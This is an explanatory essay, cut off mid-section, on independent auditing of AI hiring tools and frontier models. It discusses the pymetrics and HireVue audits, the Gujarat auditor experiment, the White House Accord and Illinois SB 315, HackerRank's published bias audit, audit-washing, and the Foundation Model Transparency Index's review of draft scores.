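The negotiation behind the 2020 audit of pymetrics, a screening company, is among the best documented between an AI auditor and a client. Researchers later wrote an open letter in response to how the company marketed the result.

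To build a model for an employer, pymetrics asked 50 to 100 of the employer's best performers in a job to play twelve computer games based on psychological studies. Its software learned how their play differed from a comparison group's, then scored applicants who played the same games. It typically labelled the top 30% "highly recommended", the next 20% "recommended" and the bottom half "not recommended". Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it on past players who had volunteered their race and sex, usually more than 10,000 of them. It promised that the lowest impact ratio would be at least 0.8 at both cut-offs.

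In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) explain how they tried to protect their independence. Their employer, Northeastern University, signed a contract with pymetrics in March 2020, and they carried out the audit that summer.

The pymetrics auditors first had to decide whether to take the company's money. They considered working for free, but this would have set a precedent that only auditors with other income could follow, and the team included graduate students whose labour would have gone unpaid. Instead, pymetrics paid the university a grant, all of it before the auditors delivered their findings, so the company could not withhold money because of a bad result. It also paid for computing. This arrangement keeps the fee from depending on the verdict, but an auditor might still hope for a second grant.

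The auditors did not tell pymetrics which tests they planned, though it knew that they would examine how it trained and tested its models and that they might use synthetic data. During a day of introductory meetings, they asked only general questions to avoid revealing their focus. When they later needed extra data or help running the code, they did not explain why. Keeping the tests secret takes almost no effort and is a valuable safeguard, because a client that knows the tests can prepare for them.

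If the auditors found a problem, pymetrics would have 30 days to fix it before the auditors could discuss it in public. The auditors borrowed this rule from cybersecurity, where publishing a flaw immediately can help attackers. A biased hiring model harms applicants even if nobody exploits it, so the better argument for the delay is that it makes companies more willing to take part. The company could review the auditors' documents, but the auditors kept the final say over the text. The confidentiality terms covered only source code, data and internal manuals, and the auditors put the contract and the budget online.

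The contract called for a report that pymetrics would distribute to its customers. The auditors and pymetrics agreed to write an academic paper together only after the audit had ended, when the company knew it had passed. The auditors had the right to publish unfavourable results on their own, so pymetrics could not have suppressed a failure. But a company that fails has much less reason to help its auditors write a paper, so published audits of this cooperative kind may look better than the industry as a whole. According to Wilson and colleagues, the company's co-authors contributed to the paper's background, design and discussion but did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results.

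### Five questions and their answers

The audit asked whether pymetrics' process did what the company claimed. The table gives the five questions in plain terms.

| Question | What the auditors did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? | Read the source code | It does, for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups. |
| Do the models use race or sex as an input? | Examined the code and training data | They do not, and the training data had no overt stand-ins such as postcodes. |
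| Could corrupted or biased training data get an unfair model past the tests? | Manipulated the data on an employer's staff | They could not produce a biased model that the tests missed. |
| Could human error or malice release an unfair model? | Examined the company's review procedure | The software would not prevent it, but manual review gave reasonable protection. |
| Could assumptions made in preparing the data mislead the tests? | Tried other ways of filling in missing values | The choice of method made no substantive difference. |

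For the third question, the auditors imagined a dishonest employer who might supply data only from employees of one race and sex, or have one person play the games 50 times to invent 50 employees. Some of the manipulated data led to models that failed the four-fifths test, and the software then stopped. In other cases, the software removed the bias.

On the fourth question, the audit found that a data scientist at pymetrics could train a model, skip the bias tests and upload it, because the production system did not rerun the tests. To prevent this, the company required the data scientist to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions, which a colleague then reviewed together with the code. Wilson and colleagues considered this reasonable protection because two people would have to collude to release a biased model deliberately. They judged the procedure by its design, though, and did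 not count how often reviewers caught mistakes.

The fifth question needed the most statistical work. Players sometimes skipped a game or part of one, and pymetrics filled each gap with the median value for all players. This could distort the results because some groups skipped more often than others, and groups also played differently. For example, men and women differed significantly on 19 of the 64 measured features by one statistical test and on 30 by another. The auditors then filled the gaps with more accurate methods and reran the bias test on the model that pymetrics had chosen. The model still satisfied the four-fifths rule, even with a cut-off at the 80th percentile, which is stricter than either of the company's usual ones.

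The auditors could not directly check whether the test group resembled the applicants for a given job. pymetrics gave them an internal study of about 40,000 people and data on where its players lived and which jobs its models covered. This evidence showed a varied group of players, about 40% of them from the United States, and the auditors called it "some reassurance", but the company had produced all of it.

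The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to the limits they had listed, including their assumption that the company was acting in good faith. They received the code for seven completed models, five of which came from a random sample that pymetrics itself drew. They spent most of their time on one other model, for which they also had the data. Watching an employee build and release a model gave them some confirmation that the code was genuine. Brookings praises the audit as far more thorough than HireVue's, but recommends that auditors generally should not assume good faith and should look for signs of manipulation in whatever the client provides.

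Wilson and colleagues attribute much of the audit's success to pymetrics having already adopted and documented practices that outsiders could check. A company with vague promises and poor records would have been harder to audit and less likely to volunteer.

### What the exclusions left unknown

Before the audit began, the auditors agreed not to question three of the company's choices. These were its use of the four-fifths rule and the impact ratio, its categories of race and sex (including its decision not to test combinations of them), and its policy of testing models for bias after training instead of removing bias beforehand. The auditors also chose to leave out several other subjects, sometimes because they lacked the expertise.

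The exclusion of combinations can hide a large disparity. Suppose that a tool screens 400 applicants:

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |
| White women | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Black men | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Black women | 100 | 30 | 0.3 |

The tool advances 80 of 200 women and 100 of 200 men, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The ratio for Black applicants is also 0.8. The tool passes both tests, yet Black women advance at 0.6 times the rate of every other group. The audit contains no evidence that pymetrics' models behaved like this, but it does not rule it out.

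The company was interested in testing combinations of race and gender, but it excluded them because federal guidelines did not require such tests and it feared legal trouble if it chose a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators had not set. That may explain why a company would not promise equal results for Black women, but it is a weaker reason for not measuring those results, because an auditor can report a ratio without requiring anyone to change the model. New York City later made its compulsory audits cover these combinations.

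The auditors also gave up other definitions of fairness when they accepted the four-fifths rule. One is based on differential validity, or whether a score predicts job performance better for some groups than for others. A tool that advanced equal shares of men and women would have an impact ratio of 1, even if it identified the best men accurately and chose among the women almost at random. Wilson and colleagues list differential validity as an open question.

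An even larger gap is that the audit did not examine whether the games measure anything that matters for the job. The auditors were computer scientists and considered this question beyond their competence. pymetrics showed them a confidential presentation of its own validation studies, and they encouraged the company to publish the results. Satisfying the four-fifths rule does not show that a selection method is related to the job, since a lottery with enough applicants would also satisfy it. An employer may have to show that relationship in a disparate-impact case, and the audit would not help.

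Finally, the audit covered models before release. pymetrics said it tested them again on real applicants and withdrew any that failed, but the auditors did not check this. They also made no claims about models customised for particular employers. A job applicant could not tell from the audit whether the model that rejected them had an impact ratio of 0.8 in practice.

Some of these limits were sensible, since no audit can cover everything, and the auditors published their exclusions in detail so that readers could judge the result. Problems arise when a company reduces several pages of limits to the statement that it passed an independent audit.

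### HireVue and the audit behind an agreement

The consultancy ORCAA worked for HireVue under a much narrower scope. According to Brookings, the auditors reviewed documents on just one of the company's assessments, which they judged to meet a legal standard of non-discrimination. They also held interviews about how the company could improve, but did not analyse its data independently or test its models.

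ORCAA acknowledged in its report that the assessment did not represent HireVue's models in general, and that the review did not cover the types most likely to produce biased results. HireVue's January 2021 press release nevertheless suggested a broader endorsement of its assessments, and Brookings accuses the company of misrepresenting the audit in it. HireVue also required readers of the report to accept a non-disclosure agreement, so anyone who described in detail a discrepancy between the press release and the report could face legal risk.

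The dispute concerned what HireVue implied about assessments that nobody had audited. Even if ORCAA did everything in its contract honestly and competently, the public would still have been misled. Brookings gives the audit some credit, since it may have helped HireVue improve its tools and was slightly more open than a purely private review. But the paper suggests that, under clear professional standards, the work might be called a case study or review rather than an audit.

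Brookings also points out that academics with other sources of income did the more thorough audit, while a firm that depended on its clients' fees did the less thorough one. This fits the theory that payment affects rigour, but two cases are weak evidence. The audits also differed in scope, access and the clients' willingness to cooperate, and the academics were also paid. An experiment on factories provides stronger evidence about payment.

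### An experiment on auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required many polluting plants to have an annual environmental audit. The plants chose and paid their own auditors, who measured pollution and sent reports to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe a two-year experiment in which they randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

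The new system changed the auditors' incentives in four ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one.
- A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee, which was high enough to cover the cost of taking proper measurements.
- Independent technical staff performed "back-checks", returning to a random sample of plants soon afterwards to repeat the auditors' measurements.
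- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also took their own measurements at plants under the old system and found widespread false reporting. Auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, such as soot and dust, when the true figure was about 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, as one would expect if they were inventing numbers that would pass.

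Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied with the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants under the new one. This is good evidence that the incentives made the difference, since these auditors' skill and character were the same in both places.

Plants under the new system also reduced their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. The worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction because they had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, but it usually saved such penalties for extreme violations.

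### How far the experiment applies to AI

Under the old system in Gujarat, as in the market for AI audits, the client chose the auditor, paid the fee and could take its business elsewhere. The experiment shows that auditors in this position may report falsely on a large scale, even when they measure something as concrete as dust. No comparable experiment has measured how often AI auditors report falsely.

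The experiment also does not separate the effects of the four changes. A city that paid AI auditors from a central fund but let clients choose them could not assume it would see the same improvement. To reproduce the results, an official would need to adopt the whole system or run a new trial of its parts.

Back-checks would work well for some AI criteria. A second auditor could easily recalculate an impact ratio from the same records and expose an invented figure. Back-checks would work less well for criteria that require judgement, such as whether a client has justified its definition of a positive outcome. If two auditors disagree about that, the first may be dishonest, or the criterion may be vague. An AI regulator would need to know how often honest auditors disagree before it could punish anyone for a discrepancy.

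Random assignment requires a pool of auditors who can all do the work. Gujarat already had approved environmental auditors who measured the same pollutants at every plant. AI auditing has no settled qualifications, and a specialist in hiring tools may know little about content moderation. Companies would also have to show code and data to an auditor they had not picked. pymetrics kept its code on a machine it controlled. A similar arrangement could ease that concern, but somebody would have to make the company accept it.

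The changes would do little about scope. Authorities in Gujarat decided which pollutants auditors had to measure, so a plant could not agree with its auditor to leave out dust. pymetrics and its auditors agreed to leave out combinations of race and sex, and ORCAA looked at a single assessment. A randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund, would have produced an equally narrow report under the same scope. The experiment supports having someone other than the client choose and pay the auditor, but for AI a regulator would also have to set a minimum scope.

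Plants in Gujarat also had to submit to audits, and the regulator could shut them down, whereas a vendor that volunteers for an audit can stop if the terms become too strict.

### The White House Accord

In the United States, the most prominent new commitments to outside auditing cover frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems) rather than hiring tools, but they raise the same question of who picks and pays the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. It adds that publishing more information cannot close the gap alone, because many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential, so someone the public trusts has to examine them in private.

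On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary two-page agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection that companies should have: internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

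The board committee could give an auditor some protection, because the auditor would report to directors who did not build the model, but the timetable weakens this protection. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies agreed in December to hire their auditors by the 31st. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their technical controls in place, and they only "aim" to hold a committee meeting by that date. A company could therefore choose its auditor before its committee meets and before the company has settled the standards the auditor will examine. The companies set no date by which the auditors must finish.

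The accord has also drawn criticism from auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep their promise even if one commissioned a thorough audit and the other a superficial one. Desai is particularly concerned about evaluators who assess controls they helped to design, and about customers who mistake a narrow report for a general endorsement, as happened with HireVue. The proposed remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins and independent review of the auditors' work.

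Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and would benefit from rules that favoured accredited firms. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor at A-LIGN, another firm in the business, also calls for rules, partly to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Despite this commercial interest, the criticism has some support from Gujarat, where auditors had little reason to spend money on proper measurements when plants did not want them. But accreditation rules written around established firms could exclude academics such as Wilson and colleagues, who carried out the most thorough of the hiring audits described here.

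In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether the terms on which Anthropic gives independent evaluators access can produce real oversight.

### Illinois's rules for auditors

Illinois has gone further than the accord by making audits compulsory for large developers of frontier models under SB 315, signed in July 2026. Annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits in its frontier AI law.

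The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, but the law bars either from having a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The payment also cannot depend on the audit's results, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before its signing. This rule addresses the same danger as pymetrics' advance grant. Unlike the reform in Gujarat, however, it still leaves an auditor who wants the next year's contract needing to please the developer.

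The law is stronger on access. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it publishes in redacted form. A developer therefore could not lawfully show its auditor only favourable documents if the audit reasonably required more. How well this protects the audit will depend on who decides what is "reasonably necessary" when the developer and auditor disagree.

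Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that auditors must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier AI safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase has a fairly clear meaning for company accounts, but standards bodies have yet to agree on criteria for AI, so auditors and developers may establish the best practices themselves before 2028. The audit firms that win the first contracts would then have unusual influence over what later auditors must do.

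The law also sets a minimum scope for the audit, which the accord does not. The auditor must examine the developer's internal controls for compliance and assess whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts it. The word "substantially" leaves the auditor to decide how serious a failure must be to change the opinion.

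The developer also keeps some control over the criteria. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audit as covering the law's requirements for a frontier AI framework, a document each developer writes to explain how it manages catastrophic risks. A developer that makes specific promises in its framework gives the auditor more to check, and more grounds for an adverse opinion, than one that stays as vague as the law permits.

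## Which parts of an audit should be public?

People who call for public audits may want anything from a one-line verdict to every applicant's records. An audit produces six things that the auditor or client could publish, and each helps a reader check something different.

| Layer | What a reader can check | What a reader still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | What the auditor looked for, and what the list omits | Whether the auditor applied them properly |
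| Test methods | Whether the tests suit the criteria and another auditor could repeat them | Whether the auditor followed them |
| Evidence, such as data, code and records | Whether the calculations and judgements are right | What the client kept from the auditor |
| Finding on each criterion | Where the client did well or badly | Whether the evidence supports the finding |
| Audit opinion | The overall result and the level of assurance | What the result covers |
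| Client's reply | What the client disputes | Who is right |

For a hiring tool, the best default is to publish everything except the raw evidence and any test cases the auditor plans to reuse, which a regulator could inspect in confidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes publishing less for developers of the most capable models. The company's board, and sometimes regulators, would receive the full report, while the public would get a standard summary of the scope, level of assurance and conclusions. That may suit systems whose test results could help someone build a weapon, but few hiring tools carry that risk.

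### A published audit of HackerRank

HackerRank sells coding tests that employers give to job applicants. One of its tools flags applicants who appear to have had outside help, and the employer can replay their work before deciding. In July 2024 the audit firm BABL AI passed the tool under New York City's hiring law, which requires employers to publish a summary of their audit results.

BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results of the HackerRank's Plagiarism Detection System* (2024) sets out all fourteen of the firm's criteria, with their sub-criteria and a "PASS" against each. It defines a positive outcome as not being flagged. The table shows its results for the four largest racial and ethnic groups, with the share flagged added for comparison:

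| Group | Share flagged | Share not flagged | Published impact ratio | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.140 | 0.860 | 1.000 | 1,127 |
| Asian | 0.165 | 0.835 | 0.971 | 1,184 |
| White | 0.226 | 0.774 | 0.900 | 1,797 |
| Black | 0.238 | 0.762 | 0.866 | 1,070 |

Anyone can check the impact ratios with a calculator. The ratio for Black applicants should be 0.762 / 0.860 = 0.886, so the published figure has one wrong digit. Another table, which splits the groups by sex, lists 807 Black men and 807 Black women, but the audit had only 1,070 Black applicants in total. The same table gives rates of 0.839 and 0.833 for white men and women, and 0.774 and 0.772 for Asian men and women. Those rates fit the first table only if someone swapped the "White" and "Asian" labels in one of the tables.

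HackerRank hosts the report as a web page, so these may be copying errors rather than mistakes in the audit. None of them lowers a large group's ratio below 0.8. But readers cannot tell whether the tool flags white or Asian applicants more often. If BABL AI had published only its opinion, they would not have known there was a problem.

The published rates also show that the tool flagged Black applicants 1.7 times as often as Hispanic applicants (23.8% versus 14.0%). The z-test that the criteria prescribe gives about 5.9 for this gap, well above the 1.96 threshold, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. HackerRank did not have to justify the gap because the criteria require that only when the impact ratio falls below 0.8, and the ratio here was 0.886. Because BABL AI disclosed its definition of a positive outcome, a critic could reasonably argue that an auditor should instead judge a cheating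 detector by how often it accuses people.

### What outsiders could not verify

BABL AI warns in its audit report on HackerRank that the information under each criterion "is not documentary evidence". The criteria require error estimates and a calculation of statistical significance. HackerRank passed both, but the report omits the results. Readers can calculate the significance from the published rates. The error estimates are harder to reconstruct because HackerRank did not know the applicants' race or sex and used open-source software to infer them from their names. The report does not name the software or give its error rate. If the software is often wrong, the real gaps between groups could be larger or smaller than the published ones.

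The guesses also raise a legal question. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that New York's rules do not allow bias audits to use inferred demographic data. BABL AI draws attention to the guesses in its report but did not modify its opinion because of them. It considers the dataset likely to count as "test data", which the rules allow when a tool's real-world records are insufficient. A lawyer could dispute that reading only because BABL AI disclosed where the labels came from.

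HackerRank ran the test on 10 May 2023, more than fourteen months before the opinion, using data from November 2022 to February 2023. The criteria normally require a test less than a year old when the audit starts, but they allow exceptions if the client justifies them. Without the audit's start date or a justification, readers cannot tell how HackerRank met this requirement.

Even perfect data on race and sex would not show whether the flags were correct. The audit did not measure whether the tool wrongly flagged honest applicants from one group more often than those from another. Its governance findings identify a committee and a contact address but give no example of the committee's decisions. The audit reports that a spreadsheet and notes exist for the risk assessment, but not which risks they contain.

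BABL AI claims "reasonable assurance" that HackerRank's statements are free from material misstatement. It calls a misstatement material if it could reasonably be expected to influence stakeholders' decisions, but it sets no numerical threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether an error of 0.02 in an impact ratio would have changed the opinion. BABL AI's opinion is that HackerRank prepared its bias testing and results in accordance with the criteria "in all material respects", which is a judgment about the company's testing rather than the detector's fairness.

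The firm states that it meets the definitions of independence in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on company auditors, and those of ForHumanity, an organisation that certifies AI auditors. It also says that its fee does not depend on the result. It does not disclose the size of the fee or whether it expects more work from HackerRank, though it had also audited the same tool in 2023. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes standard disclosures alongside AI evaluations, in which auditors would report their financial ties, any non-disclosure terms, their access to the system, and the time and money they had. Readers would have learned much more about HackerRank's audit from these details than from the firm's general statement.

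The client's reply is also missing. HackerRank describes the tool and explains its choice of data in its own words, but a reader cannot tell whether it contested any draft finding.

### How often auditors publish

Despite these gaps, BABL AI disclosed far more than most auditors did a few years earlier. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock and colleagues interviewed 10 leaders in the field and collected 152 survey responses, 56 of them from people who had worked on an audit of an AI system. Of the 43 auditors they asked for a link to their audit process, seven linked to some documentation and only four linked to results. Several said that confidentiality agreements with clients prevented them from sharing.

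About 82% of respondents nevertheless wanted the law to require disclosure. 42% favoured releasing the full code, methods and outcomes, and 39% favoured releasing only key metrics. The researchers warn that their respondents may not represent the field. Most were in the United States, and only one each came from Africa, Asia and South America.

Auditors have a commercial reason not to demand disclosure. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the audit firm ORCAA, told the researchers that clients would not hire an auditor who did. This is a good reason not to rely on individual auditors to insist on disclosure, and it strengthens the case for a legal duty to publish. If every auditor had to publish, clients could not avoid disclosure by switching auditors. Companies could still avoid it by not having an audit at all, so a disclosure rule works best when audits are compulsory.

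Publishing audits does not seem to ruin an auditor's reputation. When the researchers asked respondents to name the best auditors in the field, everyone named by more than one respondent had published at least one audit. This is only weak evidence that publishing earns respect, because people are unlikely to admire work they have never seen.

New York's law has since produced many more public reports. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 44 reports covering 116 audits from July 2023 to early November 2024. But in 62% of the audits they could not identify which job an employer used the tool for, and the reports did not typically describe how much access the auditor had. Where the law requires publication, someone still has to specify what the reports must contain.

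### What public criteria make possible

Public criteria let readers compare audits of different products, and of the same product over time. BABL AI's *Harver Platform 2025 Bias Audit* (2025) covers the same three areas as the HackerRank report: disparate impact, governance and risk assessment. A buyer can compare the two to see whether the auditor asked both vendors for the same things. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that the 2023 and 2024 audits of HackerRank's plagiarism detector appeared to use data from the same period, which a reader of only one report would have missed.

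The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* points out that secrecy agreements make this kind of comparison difficult. The paper also describes an audit by the Netherlands Court of Audit, which put its framework for government algorithms online. The framework covers governance, models and data, privacy, IT controls and ethics. When the court applied it to nine algorithms, six did not meet the requirements. According to the paper, these results are hard to compare with audits elsewhere because it is not clear enough how the court carried out the work. The court was examining other public bodies, which may have been easier than getting records from a private company, but it showed that an auditor can publish both demanding criteria and the failures to meet them.

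Publishing the full list of criteria also lets readers see when an audit's scope is narrow. The HackerRank report lists nine characteristics that the audit did not test, including age and disability. In the published audit of another HackerRank tool, which checks webcam images for signs of cheating, the auditor says the results cover only one of the tool's detection modes. The auditor's stated reason is that this mode is the main one and produces the same rate as the whole system. Readers who doubt that reason know to ask about the other modes.

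Published criteria give everyone firmer grounds for a challenge. If an auditor had failed HackerRank because its test was too old, the company could have argued that one of the rule's exceptions applied. An applicants' group could use the same text to challenge a pass. Without the text, both would have to argue about what "biased" means in general, and the auditor could change the standard from one client to the next.

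### Would publication help companies cheat?

An auditor can publish its criteria while keeping its test cases secret. Some object that clients will study for the test if the criteria are public, but that risk comes mainly from publishing the test cases.

Suppose a city requires CV-ranking tools to ignore applicants' names. To pass the audit, a tool must score two CVs that differ only in name within 2 points of each other, out of 100, in at least 95% of pairs. This criterion is public, and the auditor also publishes the 200 pairs it will use. A vendor adjusts its tool until 198 of those pairs (99%) pass, but the tool treats other CVs much as it did before.

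The auditor then writes 200 new pairs by the same published method and keeps them private. Only 156 of them (78%) pass, so the tool fails. The 21-point drop is good evidence that the vendor tuned the tool to the published pairs. To pass the private test, the vendor has to reduce the effect of names on CVs it has never seen, which is what the city wanted. The auditors of pymetrics kept their tests secret for the same reason.

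Secret test cases need protection during the audit, because a vendor running the tool on its own servers could record them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that companies promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test material without consent. Auditors can also add distinctive "canary" data to the material, which may later reveal whether a model was trained on the tests. Once the auditor retires a set of cases, there is little reason to keep it secret, and publishing it lets critics look for mistakes.

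Keeping an audit criterion secret does not fix it if it is too narrow. A tool that ignores names would pass a test for name bias even if it marked down graduates of women's colleges. Hiding the test would leave the tool biased, and fewer people would notice what the test missed. The German Marshall Fund also warns that companies may stop improving once they meet the standard auditors use. It is better to revise the criterion when critics find a gap.

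A client or auditor can also cheat by running several analyses and reporting only the most favourable one, a practice researchers call "discrimination-hacking". Publishing the method before anyone sees the results makes this harder, because readers can then check whether the auditor followed it.

### Trade secrets and security

Companies often object that publication would reveal how their products work, which is a serious concern for source code but a weak one for impact ratios. HackerRank's figures, for example, show how often its detector flags each group, but a competitor could not rebuild the detector from them.

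The law may also protect trade secrets less than companies suggest. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, draw on the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that governments may limit trade secrets to inform the public about what it is buying. In 1937 the US Supreme Court upheld a law that made fertiliser producers print a chemical analysis on each package. Farley and Lansang suggest that the same reasoning could support disclosing audit results, though they do not expect courts to adopt Kapczynski's view immediately. In 2002, however, a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law requiring the disclosure of cigarette ingredients. An impact ratio seems closer to the fertiliser analysis, since it tells buyers about the product without showing competitors how to make it.

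An audit firm that spends years developing a method may want to keep it secret so that rivals can't copy it. Farley and Lansang suggest that a government could require some disclosure in exchange for a licence to perform compulsory audits. BABL AI already publishes its criteria and still sells audits, so disclosure evidently doesn't always put an auditor out of business.

Security is a better reason for withholding some details, particularly when the people subject to a system want to beat it. Farley and Lansang give the example of exam-monitoring software, where full transparency might show cheats how to avoid detection. The same applies to HackerRank's detector. An auditor should not publish the exact behaviour that triggers a flag, but can safely publish how often the tool flags honest applicants in each group.

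*Frontier AI Auditing* compares this problem to arms control, where the information that would prove compliance is often too sensitive to share. One answer is to vet the auditors and divide the most sensitive material among them. Another is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement about private data without revealing the data. HackerRank could in principle use one to prove that it had calculated 0.886 correctly from a particular file. The proof would not show that the file was complete or that the software's estimates of people's race were correct, so an auditor would still have to examine the records. These methods need more research before companies can use them cheaply at scale.

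### Legal liability

Publishing audit results can give evidence to people who want to sue. A rejected Black applicant could cite the gap in HackerRank's flag rates, for example, although the gap alone would not prove unlawful discrimination. *Who Audits the Auditors?* reports that Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the audit firm Parity, said many companies' legal teams believe they have some protection if they do not know how much their models discriminate. Such a company may refuse even a private audit, and a duty to publish gives it another reason.

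Farley and Lansang propose a safe harbour that would give a company that failed an audit a period to repair its system, during which the law would suspend claims arising from the system's use. This would encourage companies to show auditors everything, but applicants whom the system wrongly rejected during that period could be left without redress while claims were suspended. A narrower version could suspend only regulators' fines. It would reassure companies less, but applicants could still pursue their claims during the repair period.

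A client might also sue its auditor over an honest report that hurt the client's sales or share price, and audit firms usually have far less money than the companies they examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, with limits so that someone remains liable for harm. Without this protection, an auditor might soften a finding before publication for fear of being sued.

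### Audit-washing

Audit-washing is the use of a weak or narrow audit to suggest that a system has broad approval. In a well-known example, HireVue's press release implied that a review of one assessment covered its products generally. According to Farley and Lansang, even ORCAA could not answer accusations that the narrow scope of its review was misleading, because the full findings were under a non-disclosure agreement.

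Publishing an audit report does not always stop vendors from exaggerating what it found. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), on a soft-skills test sold by the company Harver, circulates with a cover note claiming that compliance with the audit requirements ensures "our tools are fair and unbiased". BABL AI's audits do not support such a broad claim, and in its HackerRank report the firm expressly declined to certify the tool as "bias-free". Gerchick and colleagues found another vendor claiming that an audit had kept its screening features free of any bias, although the public version of the audit did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group.

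The choice of standard can mislead in the same way. The German Marshall Fund describes privacy assessments that US regulators required of companies after violations. The assessments measured each company against its own goals, and Google's suggested perfect compliance during a period when courts ruled against it in several cases.

The most useful defence against misleading publicity is to put the scope and exclusions next to the opinion, in the same document and the same type size. "Passed for race and sex, using guessed demographic data; age, disability and accuracy not tested" is much harder to turn into an advertisement than "PASS". *Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes that the auditor attest that a company's public summary is fair. For the same reason, an audit contract should let the auditor correct the client's public claims without the client's permission.

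Readers also need to know about the audits that clients fail. Gerchick and colleagues found no published BABL AI audit with a failing result. Its clients may prepare well, or failures may go unpublished, because under the method described in the HackerRank report, the auditor drafts the report and certifies the system if the client passes. If auditors had to register every audit with a regulator when it began, and publish the outcome even if the client failed or withdrew, buyers could judge how hard it is to pass.

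## What may a client challenge after seeing the draft scores?

Suppose that an auditor's draft report on a hiring tool finds no evidence that the vendor's bias committee has ever met. The vendor reads the draft before publication and objects. It might say any of the following:

- The minutes were in the file, and the auditor missed them.
- The minutes exist, but the vendor forgot to submit them.
- The committee had never met, but it met yesterday, and here are the minutes.
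- A committee is a poor way to control bias, so the auditor should drop the criterion.

If the auditor overlooked meeting minutes that the client had submitted, the finding is wrong and the auditor should change it. Accepting minutes that the client forgot to submit also makes the finding more accurate, but a client that can always add evidence later has less reason to submit everything the first time. If the client holds a meeting after seeing the draft, the facts have changed, and the auditor has to decide whether the report should cover the period before or after the meeting. If the client objects to a criterion, whoever has authority over the rubric needs to answer. Lam and colleagues' audit for New York lets the client raise only factual errors and material omissions.

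A review procedure has to specify which of these replies the auditor will accept, who sees the draft, how long they have to answer, what evidence they must supply, who decides, and how much of the exchange becomes public. Audit firms seldom publish such exchanges, so the best-documented case comes from outside the audit industry.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton, scores what developers of foundation models disclose. Foundation models are general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, that other companies build products on. The index does not assess how a decision system treats people. The developers do not pay for it, so it shows how a review of draft scores works when the companies being scored have no fee to withhold.

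The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. One is whether the company discloses the size of its model, and another concerns the wages of the people who prepare its training data. Each "yes" earns one point.

Two researchers score every indicator separately, then discuss disagreements until they agree. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues scored ten companies in the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), and the two scorers agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 scores. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.67. When the scorers disagreed, it was usually because one had overlooked information or they had read the indicator differently.

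Two members of one team who read the same documents can also make the same mistake, and their scores will then agree even though both are wrong. The researchers suggested in 2024 that later editions might use scorers from outside the team.

### The 2023 review

Each company received its 100 draft scores, with the source and reasoning for each, and had two business weeks to reply. To contest a score, a company had to point to information that was public by 15 September 2023. This cutoff prevented companies from gaining points by publishing missing figures after seeing their drafts.

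All ten companies replied, and eight contested specific scores. Those eight raised about 70 objections, which led to a combined net gain of 10 points, or about one point for every seven objections.

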